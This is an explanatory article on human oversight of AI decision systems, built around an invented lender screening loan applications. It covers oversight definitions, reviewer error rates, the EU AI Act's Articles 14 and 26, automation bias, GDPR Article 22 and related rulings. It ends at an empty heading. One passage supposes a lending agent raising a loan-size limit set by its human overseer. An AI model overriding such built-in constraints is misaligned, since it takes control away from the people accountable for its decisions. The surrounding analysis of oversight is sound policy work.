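# Whether AI oversight can be automated, and what human-in-the-loop requirements then mean

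## What human oversight of AI is

Human oversight of AI is the monitoring of an AI system by people who can understand it and correct or stop it. Laws and company policies require it for systems that help make consequential decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. The requirement rests on the assumption that a person who checks the system will catch its mistakes. Organisations have also begun to use automated oversight, in which a second AI system, the AI reviewer, does the checking. This raises the question of what purpose a human check would still serve if an AI reviewer did the checking better than a person.

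In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers install an automatic control system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure that it is doing the job properly. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy watchdog, quotes her conclusion in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." Bainbridge still left the operator the job of judging, at a more general level, whether the computer's decisions were acceptable. Machines may now be better than the operator at checking the work as well as doing it.

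### A lender as the running example

In an invented example, a lender receives 2,000 loan applications a day. An AI system reads each one and recommends approval or refusal. It gets 2% of them wrong, or 40 a day. Two staff members must confirm each recommendation before it takes effect.

A recommendation is wrong if the lender's own criteria, applied carefully to the true facts, would have given the opposite answer. The 40 wrong recommendations include both refusals of people who qualify and approvals of people who don't, and nothing distinguishes them from the 1,960 sound ones. This example starts with the simpler case, in which every application has a right answer. In real lending, two careful loan officers can disagree about the same file.

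### A working definition and four tasks

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The paper came out of a week-long meeting of researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law at Schloss Dagstuhl, Germany, in the summer of 2025. Under its definition, one or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Technology may support them. Because oversight must be deliberate, a clerk who happens to notice an odd refusal while filing it is not an overseer, since nobody gave the clerk that role or trained them for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe.

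This definition requires people to do the monitoring and intervening, but it measures success by harm avoided, and these two criteria can conflict. If a lender replaced its two staff members with an AI reviewer, it would no longer have human oversight, even though the AI reviewer might well prevent more harm. The definition also allows technical support without limiting how much, which makes it less clear what counts as human oversight. Someone who reads only the files that an AI reviewer has picked out is still, at least formally, a person monitoring with support.

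Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a cycle in which people monitor, assess the risk, decide, and intervene. To work out which parts a machine can take over, it is more useful to divide oversight into noticing a problem, judging it, intervening, and answering for the result.

Noticing means picking out the suspicious cases. Gaube and colleagues treat this as signal detection, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and acts after finding enough of them. The cues must be available, and the overseer must be able to spot them and interpret them correctly. Suppose the lender's system misreads a salary of 52,000 as 5,200 and recommends refusing the loan. If the staff see only a name and the recommendation, they can't tell this refusal from any other, however diligent they are.

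Judging means deciding whether the oddity is an error and whether it matters. Refusing a self-employed applicant with irregular income may be surprising but still correct. Some of these judgements are moral rather than factual. For example, rereading the file will not show whether it is fair to refuse everyone on a short-term contract. Gaube and colleagues count such judgements about fairness as part of oversight.

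Intervening means changing what happens, such as by reversing a recommendation, halting the system, passing a case to someone senior, or having the model retrained. This requires authority as well as the technical means. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) adopt four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The person needs enough knowledge to recognise a risk, the means to act on it, control over their own conduct, which a tired or drunk overseer lacks, and the intention to do the job properly. An employee who notices the misread salary but is not allowed to overrule the system lacks the means to act on what they know.

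Answering for the result means having to explain the decision to the applicant, a manager or a court, and bearing the consequences if it was wrong. The Dagstuhl definition does not include this because it is about preventing harm, but Faas and colleagues name accountability as the ethical reason for wanting oversight, alongside the practical reason that people can serve as a fallback when a system fails. An essay on Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional law, leaves open whether a person's mere presence implies accountability or is largely symbolic. An organisation can also blame a person who had no power over the outcome. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements in which the overseer becomes a scapegoat for failures that began with the designers or the organisation. For example, an employee at the lender could be answerable for a refusal that one machine produced and another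 checked, even though the employee never read it.

### In, on and over the loop

Lawyers and engineers more often describe oversight by where the person stands in relation to a "loop". With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person approves it, as when the lender's staff confirm each recommendation. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when the letters go out automatically but an employee monitoring them can stop them. With a human over the loop, a person sets the system's objectives and limits and reviews its overall results, as when a head of credit caps the size of loans and reviews the refusal rate once a month.

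Usage varies, most of all for "human over the loop". *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI, uses the term for a human who has strategic oversight but no fine-grained control. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) treats "over" and "on" as the same thing in its 2020 *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, and gives the example of a driver who adjusts a satellite navigation system during the trip. The distinction seems worth keeping, because someone who reviews monthly figures cannot step in while the system is deciding on a particular applicant.

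*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human in the loop from a human on the loop by their causal role. The process yields no decision without a human in the loop, whereas a human on the loop can change a process that otherwise runs on its own. The difference shows in what happens when the person does nothing. If the lender's staff go home at noon and no more letters go out, they were in the loop. If each letter goes out after an hour unless somebody objects, the staff are on the loop, even though the screen could be the same and the work could still feel like approval. When nobody is there to object, every recommendation takes effect, including any errors.

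The PDPC describes a human in the loop as retaining full control while the AI only recommends, but on Baum and Laux's account the position ensures only that nothing happens without that person's approval. Someone who approves every recommendation without examining the case (rubber-stamping) is in the loop but is not yet overseeing anything. Baum and Laux also hold that oversight proper is always a corrective role, exercised from outside the process by someone prepared for it. The same employee may hold both roles, but then has to step back from a process they take part in.

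In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would rather drop the loop metaphor. Early diagrams of remotely operated machines showed an actual loop: sensors sent readings to a controller, and the controller sent commands back to the motors. An engineer could extend the loop to include a person. A loan decision has no such return path. The researchers object that "human in the loop" now makes systems seem safe when their sellers never say what the person does, much as "greenwashing" makes products seem better for the environment. This is a fair objection to the slogan, and asking what happens when the person does nothing partly answers it. The phrase can also mislead because machine-learning engineers also use it for people who label data or give feedback to train a system, which need not involve checking any decision about an applicant.

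The positions can coexist. Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of oversight: a real-time layer for correcting single outputs, a systemic layer for monitoring the system's behaviour over many cases and having it retrained if necessary, and a compliance layer for enforcing legal and contractual duties. The lender could have its two staff members review individual decisions, an analyst track refusal rates weekly, and a compliance officer oversee the same system. Replacing one of these layers with software would leave the others in place.

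### Classifiers, agents and two kinds of mistake

The lender's AI is a classifier, a system that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, here "approve" and "refuse". An AI agent does more, though the term has no agreed definition. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes agents as systems that commonly plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. An agent at the lender might look up the applicant's credit record, write to the employer about a doubtful payslip, work out an interest rate and send the contract.

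Overseeing a classifier means checking one answer per case, while overseeing an agent means following a chain of actions, some of which nobody can undo, such as sending the letter to the employer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents generate these intermediate steps faster than a user can meaningfully review them. The IMDA describes arrangements that range from a person approving every action, through approval only at significant or critical steps, to a person who only observes and may audit the record afterwards. A single agent can therefore have a human in the loop for payments and on the loop for everything else.

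A reviewer, whether human or AI, can fail in two ways. The first is to miss a real error or dangerous action, and the miss rate is the share of these that the reviewer lets through. The second is to raise a false alarm by objecting to a sound output, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer objects to.

Both figures are needed to judge a reviewer. Someone who approves everything raises no false alarms but misses all 40 errors, while rejecting everything catches every error but also stops 1,960 sound decisions. Between these extremes, a reviewer of a given skill who demands less evidence before objecting will usually miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms.

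Because errors are rare at the lender, false alarms weigh more than one might expect. Take a reviewer with a miss rate of 25% and a false alarm rate of 5%:

- Of the 40 wrong recommendations, the reviewer catches 30 and misses 10.
- Of the 1,960 sound ones, the reviewer objects to 5%, which is 98.
- That makes 128 objections, of which 30, or fewer than one in four, are justified.

If the lender reversed every recommendation that drew an objection, it would correct 30 errors and create 98 new ones. It would end the day with 108 wrong decisions instead of 40, even though its reviewer had found three quarters of the errors. A reviewer of this quality is useful only if a person or another system then examines the 128 files and works out which objections are sound, which is the practical reason for separating noticing from judging. The most demanding standard of effectiveness in the Dagstuhl framework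 likewise requires overseers to correct faulty outputs and leave good ones alone, so that oversight does not add risks of its own.

### How oversight became the standard safeguard

Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea of a human in the loop to aviation, where the person was there to prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorised the consequential act, and to the training of machine-learning systems. The idea entered general AI principles at the end of the 2010s. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, drawn up by an expert group in 2019, made human agency and oversight one of seven key requirements. This requirement could be met with a human in the loop, on the loop or "in command", the last meaning that people determine at a high level what the system does. In 2020, the PDPC's framework proposed choosing among the options by weighing how likely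 harm is against how severe it would be. On this reasoning, an online shop that recommends food could do without human intervention.

Companies adopted the same safeguard. Wilson and colleagues count the promise of human oversight among AI developers' most popular answers to worries about bias, misinformation and accountability. It probably appeals to firms partly because they can promise it without knowing how their models reach an answer. Nearly everyone interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as the current default in organisations, and many expected a move towards a human on the loop. One interviewee, speaking about the energy industry, wanted to start with people in the loop and "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew.

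Official guidance has begun to move in the same direction. The IMDA insists that humans remain accountable for what agents do, but concedes that continuous human oversight of all their work becomes impractical at scale. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, and regular audits of the approvers to guard against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which carry the Act's strictest duties. These include credit scoring of the kind the lender does.

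## What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider is the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Article 26 adds duties for the deployer, which is the body that uses the system. If the lender bought its screening system from a software company, that company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. A lender that built its own system would be both provider and deployer.

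The duties do not yet apply to credit scoring, which the European Commission's overview *AI Act* lists as a high-risk use. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them for systems like the lender's from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### Design, aim and responsibility

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that "they can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. "Natural persons" are human beings, so an AI reviewer cannot be the overseer, although the paragraph does not forbid software that helps a human overseer. The duty includes "human-machine interface tools", so it covers the screen the staff use. A screen that showed only a name and a recommendation, and so hid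 the misread salary, would be hard to defend.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether the system is used as intended or misused in a way the provider could reasonably foresee. This aim is narrower than catching errors. Among the lender's 40 wrong recommendations a day, a discriminatory refusal clearly affects fundamental rights, but an approval that only costs the lender money probably does not, even though the lender may care about it more.

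Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, where technically feasible, or specify one for the deployer to carry out. The lender's supplier might program the system to hold back every refusal until somebody has opened the payslip, or it might instruct the lender to have a senior officer re-examine a sample of refusals each week. In both cases, the provider must identify the measures before the system goes on the market. The text allows "either one or both" types, so a provider could apparently leave all the measures for deployers to carry out, as long as the system's design still made effective oversight possible.

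Recital 73, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's binding articles, adds that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee built-in constraints that the system cannot override (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). This matters more for agents than for classifiers. For example, a loan-size limit set by the head of credit would not protect anyone if the lender's agent could raise it.

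### The five abilities of the overseer

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **Understand and monitor (4a).** Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to detect anomalies and malfunctions. The lender's staff would need to know, for instance, that the system often misreads scanned payslips.
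- **Remain aware of automation bias (4b).** This applies in particular to systems that supply information or recommendations for decisions that people take, as the lender's does.
- **Interpret the output (4c).** If the system gives an applicant a score of 70, the staff must be able to tell whether that is a probability of repayment or a rank among applicants.
- **Disregard or reverse the output (4d).** Overseers must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to override what it produced.
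- **Intervene or stop the system (4e).** A "stop" button or a similar procedure must bring it to a halt in a safe state. For the lender's classifier this is easy, because the letters can wait. It is harder to say what a safe state is for an agent that has sent a contract but not yet recorded the loan.

These abilities cover noticing, judging and intervening, but not being accountable for the result. They also only partly meet the four conditions for an effective overseer that Faas and colleagues adopt. The list covers knowledge and the means to act well, and awareness of automation bias helps somewhat with self-control. The list does not address the intention to do the job properly, which a provider could hardly supply.

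Article 14 does not in general require a person to approve each decision, although people often describe it as a human-in-the-loop rule. The lender's letters could go out automatically after an hour, and the provider would still meet all five requirements if an employee understood the system and could reverse any recommendation and halt the mailing. Whether one employee and an hour would be enough for 2,000 applications depends on what is proportionate to the risk, and the article gives no figure for that.

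### Two people for remote biometric identification

Paragraph 5 requires prior human approval only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. These people are in the loop because the deployer may not act without their confirmation.

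The word "separately" adds a good deal of protection, because a second checker who sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match has a reason to agree without looking. But the paragraph does not specify how long verification should take or what evidence a checker should examine. Two people who each glance at a pair of photographs would meet the requirement for two checkers, but whether a glance counts as verification would be open to dispute.

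Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt, but only if EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so lawmakers can lift the Act's most specific oversight rule where an error may do the most harm.

The lender has two staff members confirm each recommendation, which resembles this rule, but the Act does not require a second person for credit scoring. The lender could drop the second person if the remaining oversight was still proportionate and followed the provider's instructions.

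### The deployer's duties

Article 26(2) of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Deployers must also follow the system's instructions for use. Paragraph 3 leaves them free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures (activeMind.legal, *Article 26*). The German electrical engineering association VDE says deployers' oversight tasks also include ensuring that input data are relevant and representative, and suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise.

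Articles 14 and 26 deal with different failures. If a lender's software has an override button but managers have told staff never to press it, the provider may have met Article 14's requirements, while the lender breaches Article 26 because its overseers lack authority. If the managers encourage overrides but the software offers no way to make one, the provider breaches Article 14.

Lenders also have to plan their oversight in advance. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, a deployer that uses AI to evaluate people's credit must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using the system, and keep the assessment up to date. The assessment must describe how often the lender will use the system, whom it affects, the human oversight measures, and what the lender will do if a risk materialises. A lender that planned to have two people oversee 2,000 files a day would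 have to put that in writing, where a regulator could question it.

Article 26 does not define "necessary competence" further. It could mean experience in lending, an understanding of statistics, or both. The article does not define "necessary support" either, though this could reasonably include enough time to read a file. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council kept these requirements for people who oversee high-risk systems but loosened the AI literacy duty in Article 4. That article used to require all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now need only take measures to support AI literacy, and need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

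### What "effectively" could mean

The central word in Article 14 is "effectively", but the Act sets no threshold for it, such as a maximum miss rate, a minimum time per case or a limit on how many cases one person may oversee.

Imagine two lenders that use the same software and give their staff the same training and the same authority to overrule it. Staff at the first lender catch 30 of the 40 wrong recommendations a day, while staff at the second catch two, a miss rate of 95%. On a design reading of Article 14, both systems comply, because a competent and attentive person could oversee either. On a results reading, the second lender's record is evidence that people are not overseeing the system effectively, and somebody must explain why.

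The wording gives each reading some support. Article 14 requires that people "can" oversee systems and that overseers are "enabled" to do various things, which describes the ability to oversee rather than actual oversight. Under paragraph 2, however, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks, which it can do only if someone carries it out.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, favour something close to the results reading. Article 14 makes effectiveness the legal standard, so they reject the argument that a provider need only give overseers the means to become aware of their bias and is not responsible for whether they do. They argue that the requirement of effective oversight becomes meaningless if nobody has to check whether a measure achieved its purpose.

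This seems the better reading of the word in the article, but the second lender's poor record may be due to exhausted staff, whom the provider neither hired nor manages. A results reading therefore works only if regulators can trace a failure to the party that caused it. No court has had to choose between the readings, since the duties do not yet apply. Effectiveness is also hard to measure, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) counts it among the requirements that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address.

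### Awareness of automation bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, the clause on automation bias is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and it names only this one. They found little in the legislative history to explain the choice. The European Parliament had warned that people may come to trust an AI system more than their own judgement, and had mentioned experiments on the subject, but the final recitals omit that explanation.

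The provider must enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system, but does not have to show that they have stopped over-relying on it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify. The lender's supplier could add a banner to every screen, warning staff that people tend to trust automated recommendations too much. Staff who read the banner 2,000 times a day would in some sense be aware of automation bias, but they might still approve every recommendation.

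The clause also gives only the provider an explicit duty concerning automation bias, although the deployer controls some of its causes. Laux and Ruschemeier list factors that psychologists have identified, including tiredness, conscientiousness, training, workload, task complexity, interface design, and whether people must answer for their decisions. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload and much of the working environment. If the lender replaced its two reviewers with one, the supplier could do little about it.

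Laux and Ruschemeier try to close this gap by reading the two articles together. Article 26 requires deployers to provide "necessary" competence, training and support, and on this reading, what is necessary should depend on the risks that Article 14 identifies. Deployers would then also have to enable awareness of the bias, as far as they control its causes. They consider this interpretation at least possible, and find it plausible.

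Even so, awareness may be the wrong thing to require. Halving the number of files per person could reduce over-reliance without raising awareness of it. Read literally, the clause would count the lender's banner towards compliance but not the lighter workload. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the clause restricts remedies unnecessarily, and that if awareness proves insufficient, the word "effectively" should oblige providers and deployers to take measures that work.

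Such measures can also go too far. A provider worried about automation bias might have the system display doubts about its own recommendations, so that staff reject more of them. Some of those extra rejections would be mistakes, and applicants whom the system had rightly recommended for approval would be turned down. Article 14 does not mention the opposite of automation bias, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have left it out because they chose to tolerate human error as long as power over the decision does not shift to the machine. This would explain the text, but they found nothing in the legislative history showing that lawmakers had it in mind.

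Enforcement would also be difficult. Suppose an employee confirms the refusal that rests on the misread salary. The employee may have over-relied on the system, or may equally have read the file and made an ordinary mistake. A single decision rarely shows which happened, and re-enacting the work as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could study the training materials or check the time stamps on past decisions for signs of inattention. The documentation and records that the Act separately requires can therefore help prove what the overseers did.

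An expert also needs to know what the right decision would have been. In the lender example, every application is assumed to have a right answer, but Article 14 also covers fairness, where people may disagree about the standard. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example from Langer and colleagues in which the provider of a recruitment system treats the outcome as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's test, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The employer's overseer may reasonably judge the process fair, and the provider's percentage would not bind a court applying discrimination law. If the overseer lets the result stand, it is hard to tell whether automation bias contributed.

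Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that a company could comply with Articles 14 and 26 and still make a decision that counts as solely automated under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

### The case for open wording

A good argument for leaving "effectively" without a number is that the same article has to cover credit scoring, exam marking, sorting job applications and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. A surgeon may have seconds to react, while a loan application can wait until the next day. A rule that reviewers miss no more than 10% of errors might be far too lax for surgery and impossible to apply to essays on which two examiners disagree. A reviewer could also meet the limit by rejecting every output, which would be useless.

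On this view, the Act should state the aim and leave the detail to harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Standards bodies can revise a specification more easily than lawmakers can amend an act. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, covering all relevant biases, so that the duty changes with the evidence. The most rigorous version would require testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias. They doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would impose that expense on all high-risk systems, and suggest an alternative, a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

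The argument is a reason not to set a single number for every sector, but it isn't a reason to let providers avoid stating their own. The Act already requires providers to state an AI system's expected accuracy in its technical documentation. Article 14 could have required a similar figure for the people overseeing the system, such as the share of errors they caught in trials, and that figure could have differed between surgery and lending.

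A technical body also should not decide everything. How many qualified applicants a lender may wrongly refuse is partly a question of fairness, on which engineers have no special authority. Laux and Ruschemeier think the standards are unlikely to resolve all such questions, and warn that industry interests may capture the process of writing them.

### Dates, standards and guidelines

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, according to the 21 October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and were still developing the rest.

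This delay is one of the reasons the Parliament and Council gave for postponing the high-risk duties. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I. The Commission had proposed to tie the start to the readiness of supporting measures, but as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains, the final regulation has fixed dates. The duties will therefore begin then even if the standard on human oversight is unfinished.

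Some systems will be exempt from the new high-risk requirements for longer. The Parliament and Council clarified that a grace period covers every unit of a type and model that first lawfully reached the EU market before the relevant date, as long as the design does not change significantly. If the lender's supplier first sold its system in 2026, another lender could buy an identical copy in 2029 and it would still be exempt. How long a system stays exempt will depend largely on what counts as a significant design change, especially if its provider regularly retrains the model.

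The draft standard on oversight is prEN 18229-3. In March 2026, the Serbian standards institute's entry for the project, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), still had the subtitle "Transparency and human oversight". The version that DIN, the German standards body, published on 7 August 2026 covers only human oversight, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October as the end of the public enquiry. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, but this does not yet apply to a company that follows the draft.

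The draft's table of contents, which DIN also publishes, goes beyond the wording of Article 14 in several places. One clause covers awareness of automation bias and the next covers testing for it, a step that Laux and Ruschemeier found missing from the Act. Other clauses cover the time available to react, overloaded overseers, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. The lender could use any of these without a person approving each recommendation beforehand. Remote biometric identification has its own clauses, including one on the independence of the reviewers.

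The Commission is also writing guidelines to help companies and regulators decide which systems are high-risk. It published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, as the draft states, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the consultation would run until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

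Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists human involvement among the criteria that the draft clarifies. Article 14 already implies that a system can be high-risk even if a person takes the final decision, because its clause on automation bias singles out high-risk systems that make recommendations for people to decide on. The lender therefore cannot avoid the Act merely by having an employee confirm each refusal.

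Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, including certain systems not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can affect this review too, and that providers decide whether their own systems qualify before any authority has checked. Providers must document that decision, and authorities can request the documentation. The exemption is unlikely to help the lender, because its system makes a recommendation before any person has assessed the application.

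The Commission plans further guidelines on the high-risk requirements themselves and on the duties of providers and deployers. In the meantime, companies can turn to national advice such as the *Human oversight guideline*, which Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA) issued in December 2025 for use until harmonised standards exist.

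## What other laws count as meaningful human involvement

Data protection law restricted automated decisions long before the AI Act, in France from 1978 and in the European Community from 1995. The current rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on a contract or on consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome.

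Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations could try to avoid it by adding a token human step. Read literally, it would not cover a lender that pays someone to press "confirm" 2,000 times a day, even though applicants receive the same answers as they would from a fully automated system. Regulators and courts have therefore had to decide what counts as meaningful human involvement, which is how much a person must participate before the law stops treating a decision as solely automated.

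### Why a token step does not count

In joint guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018, the EU's national data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Human involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

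The lender's staff would fail this test if they saw only a name and a recommendation, because however hard they tried, they would not have the relevant data. They would also fail if they saw the whole file but had no authority to overrule the system. The guidelines do not specify how long a review should take or how often a reviewer should disagree.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the idea in 2023 to a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had shut down over suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than symbolic, partly because it had not explained the employees' qualifications and knowledge. An organisation that relies on a human reviewer may therefore have to prove that the review was real.

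A more recent Uber case was simpler because the regulator found no human review at all. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, summarises the decision in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's system automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. After complaints from 171 French drivers, the Dutch authority imposed the fine for these decisions and for telling drivers too little about them. Its deputy chair said a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has appealed.

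It is easier to prove that nobody reviewed a decision than that somebody reviewed it badly. Regulators may soon face more cases of poor review, since the EDPB has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its coordinated enforcement in 2027. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* predicts that the authorities will test whether human review is real, whatever employers call their tools.

In its 2025 paper on oversight, the EDPS goes further than the guidelines, although the paper expressly offers no legal interpretation. It says it is wrong to assume that a decision is not automated if a human supervises the system. If operators accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, which some researchers call "quasi-automation". One example is a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made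 the final decision but frequently followed the rating. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants deployers to presume that the system is acting alone and to organise effective oversight accordingly.

The paper also defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, which is a different test from the one in the guidelines. The reviewer with a miss rate of 25% and a false alarm rate of 5% would probably meet the guidelines' conditions if they read every file and had full authority. Under the EDPS's definition, their involvement would not be meaningful, because their objections would increase the lender's wrong decisions from 40 to 108 a day.

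### The SCHUFA judgment on credit scores

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on who makes a decision when one company produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a low score for a woman, and a lender had then refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA what the score was based on, it gave her only general information and argued that the lenders it contracted with made the actual decisions.

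The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges also wanted applicants to be able to get an explanation. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe them one under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender could not give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

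Under the ruling, adding a person at the end of a process does not necessarily take the earlier steps outside Article 22. It is less clear how far this applies to the running example, in which the lender operates the screening system itself. Its staff could rely on the recommendations just as heavily, but the gap that worried the court is smaller because one company makes both the recommendation and the final decision, and can be asked to explain both.

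It is also hard to tell whether a decision-maker "draws strongly" on a system's output by counting how often they agree with it. The lender's system is right in 98% of cases, so perfectly careful staff would confirm 1,960 of its 2,000 recommendations, while staff who never opened a file would confirm all 2,000.

A further ruling, in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company in Austria that refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice held that such customers are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It suggested that this could include how far different data would have changed the result. This information can sometimes help applicants catch an error that a hurried reviewer missed. The applicant whose salary the lender's system misread as 5,200, for example, would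 see the mistake at once if told that an income of 30,000 would have led to approval.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

Article 22 has not changed so far, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has already postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The amendment would replace the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions with a list of cases in which they are permitted. Under the amendment, an automated decision could also count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

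The second change matters more for the lender. At present, an applicant can argue that automation is not "necessary" when staff could read the file. Under the proposal, that argument would fail, and the lender could dismiss its two reviewers as long as it offered human intervention to applicants who asked.

The EDPB and EDPS responded with a joint opinion in February 2026. They pointed out that in SCHUFA the Court of Justice had read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, and asked lawmakers to word it as one. They accepted that the possibility of a human decision should not rule out automation, but wanted this clarification kept out of the article, in case companies took it to mean that any contract justified automation. They also wanted the preamble to say that automation is necessary only if no equally effective and less intrusive means exists.

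Member states moved towards this position. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on the April compromise text, describes an Article 22 that remains a prohibition with limited exemptions and leaves the point about contracts to the preamble. The Council announced its negotiating position in October, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that talks with the European Parliament would follow. Lawmakers had not finished by 19 November 2026, when a coalition of campaign groups appealed to them in *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (LDH, 2026).

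EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, fears that the Commission's version would make automated decisions the default in areas such as credit and employment, and reduce human intervention to a formality. The intervention that applicants request afterwards could well become one. But the existing rule also encourages token human involvement, because a company that isn't allowed to automate a decision openly has a reason to hire someone to click "confirm". If the law permitted automation with safeguards, fewer companies would need to pretend that a person makes the decision.

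### Definitions in Britain and the United States

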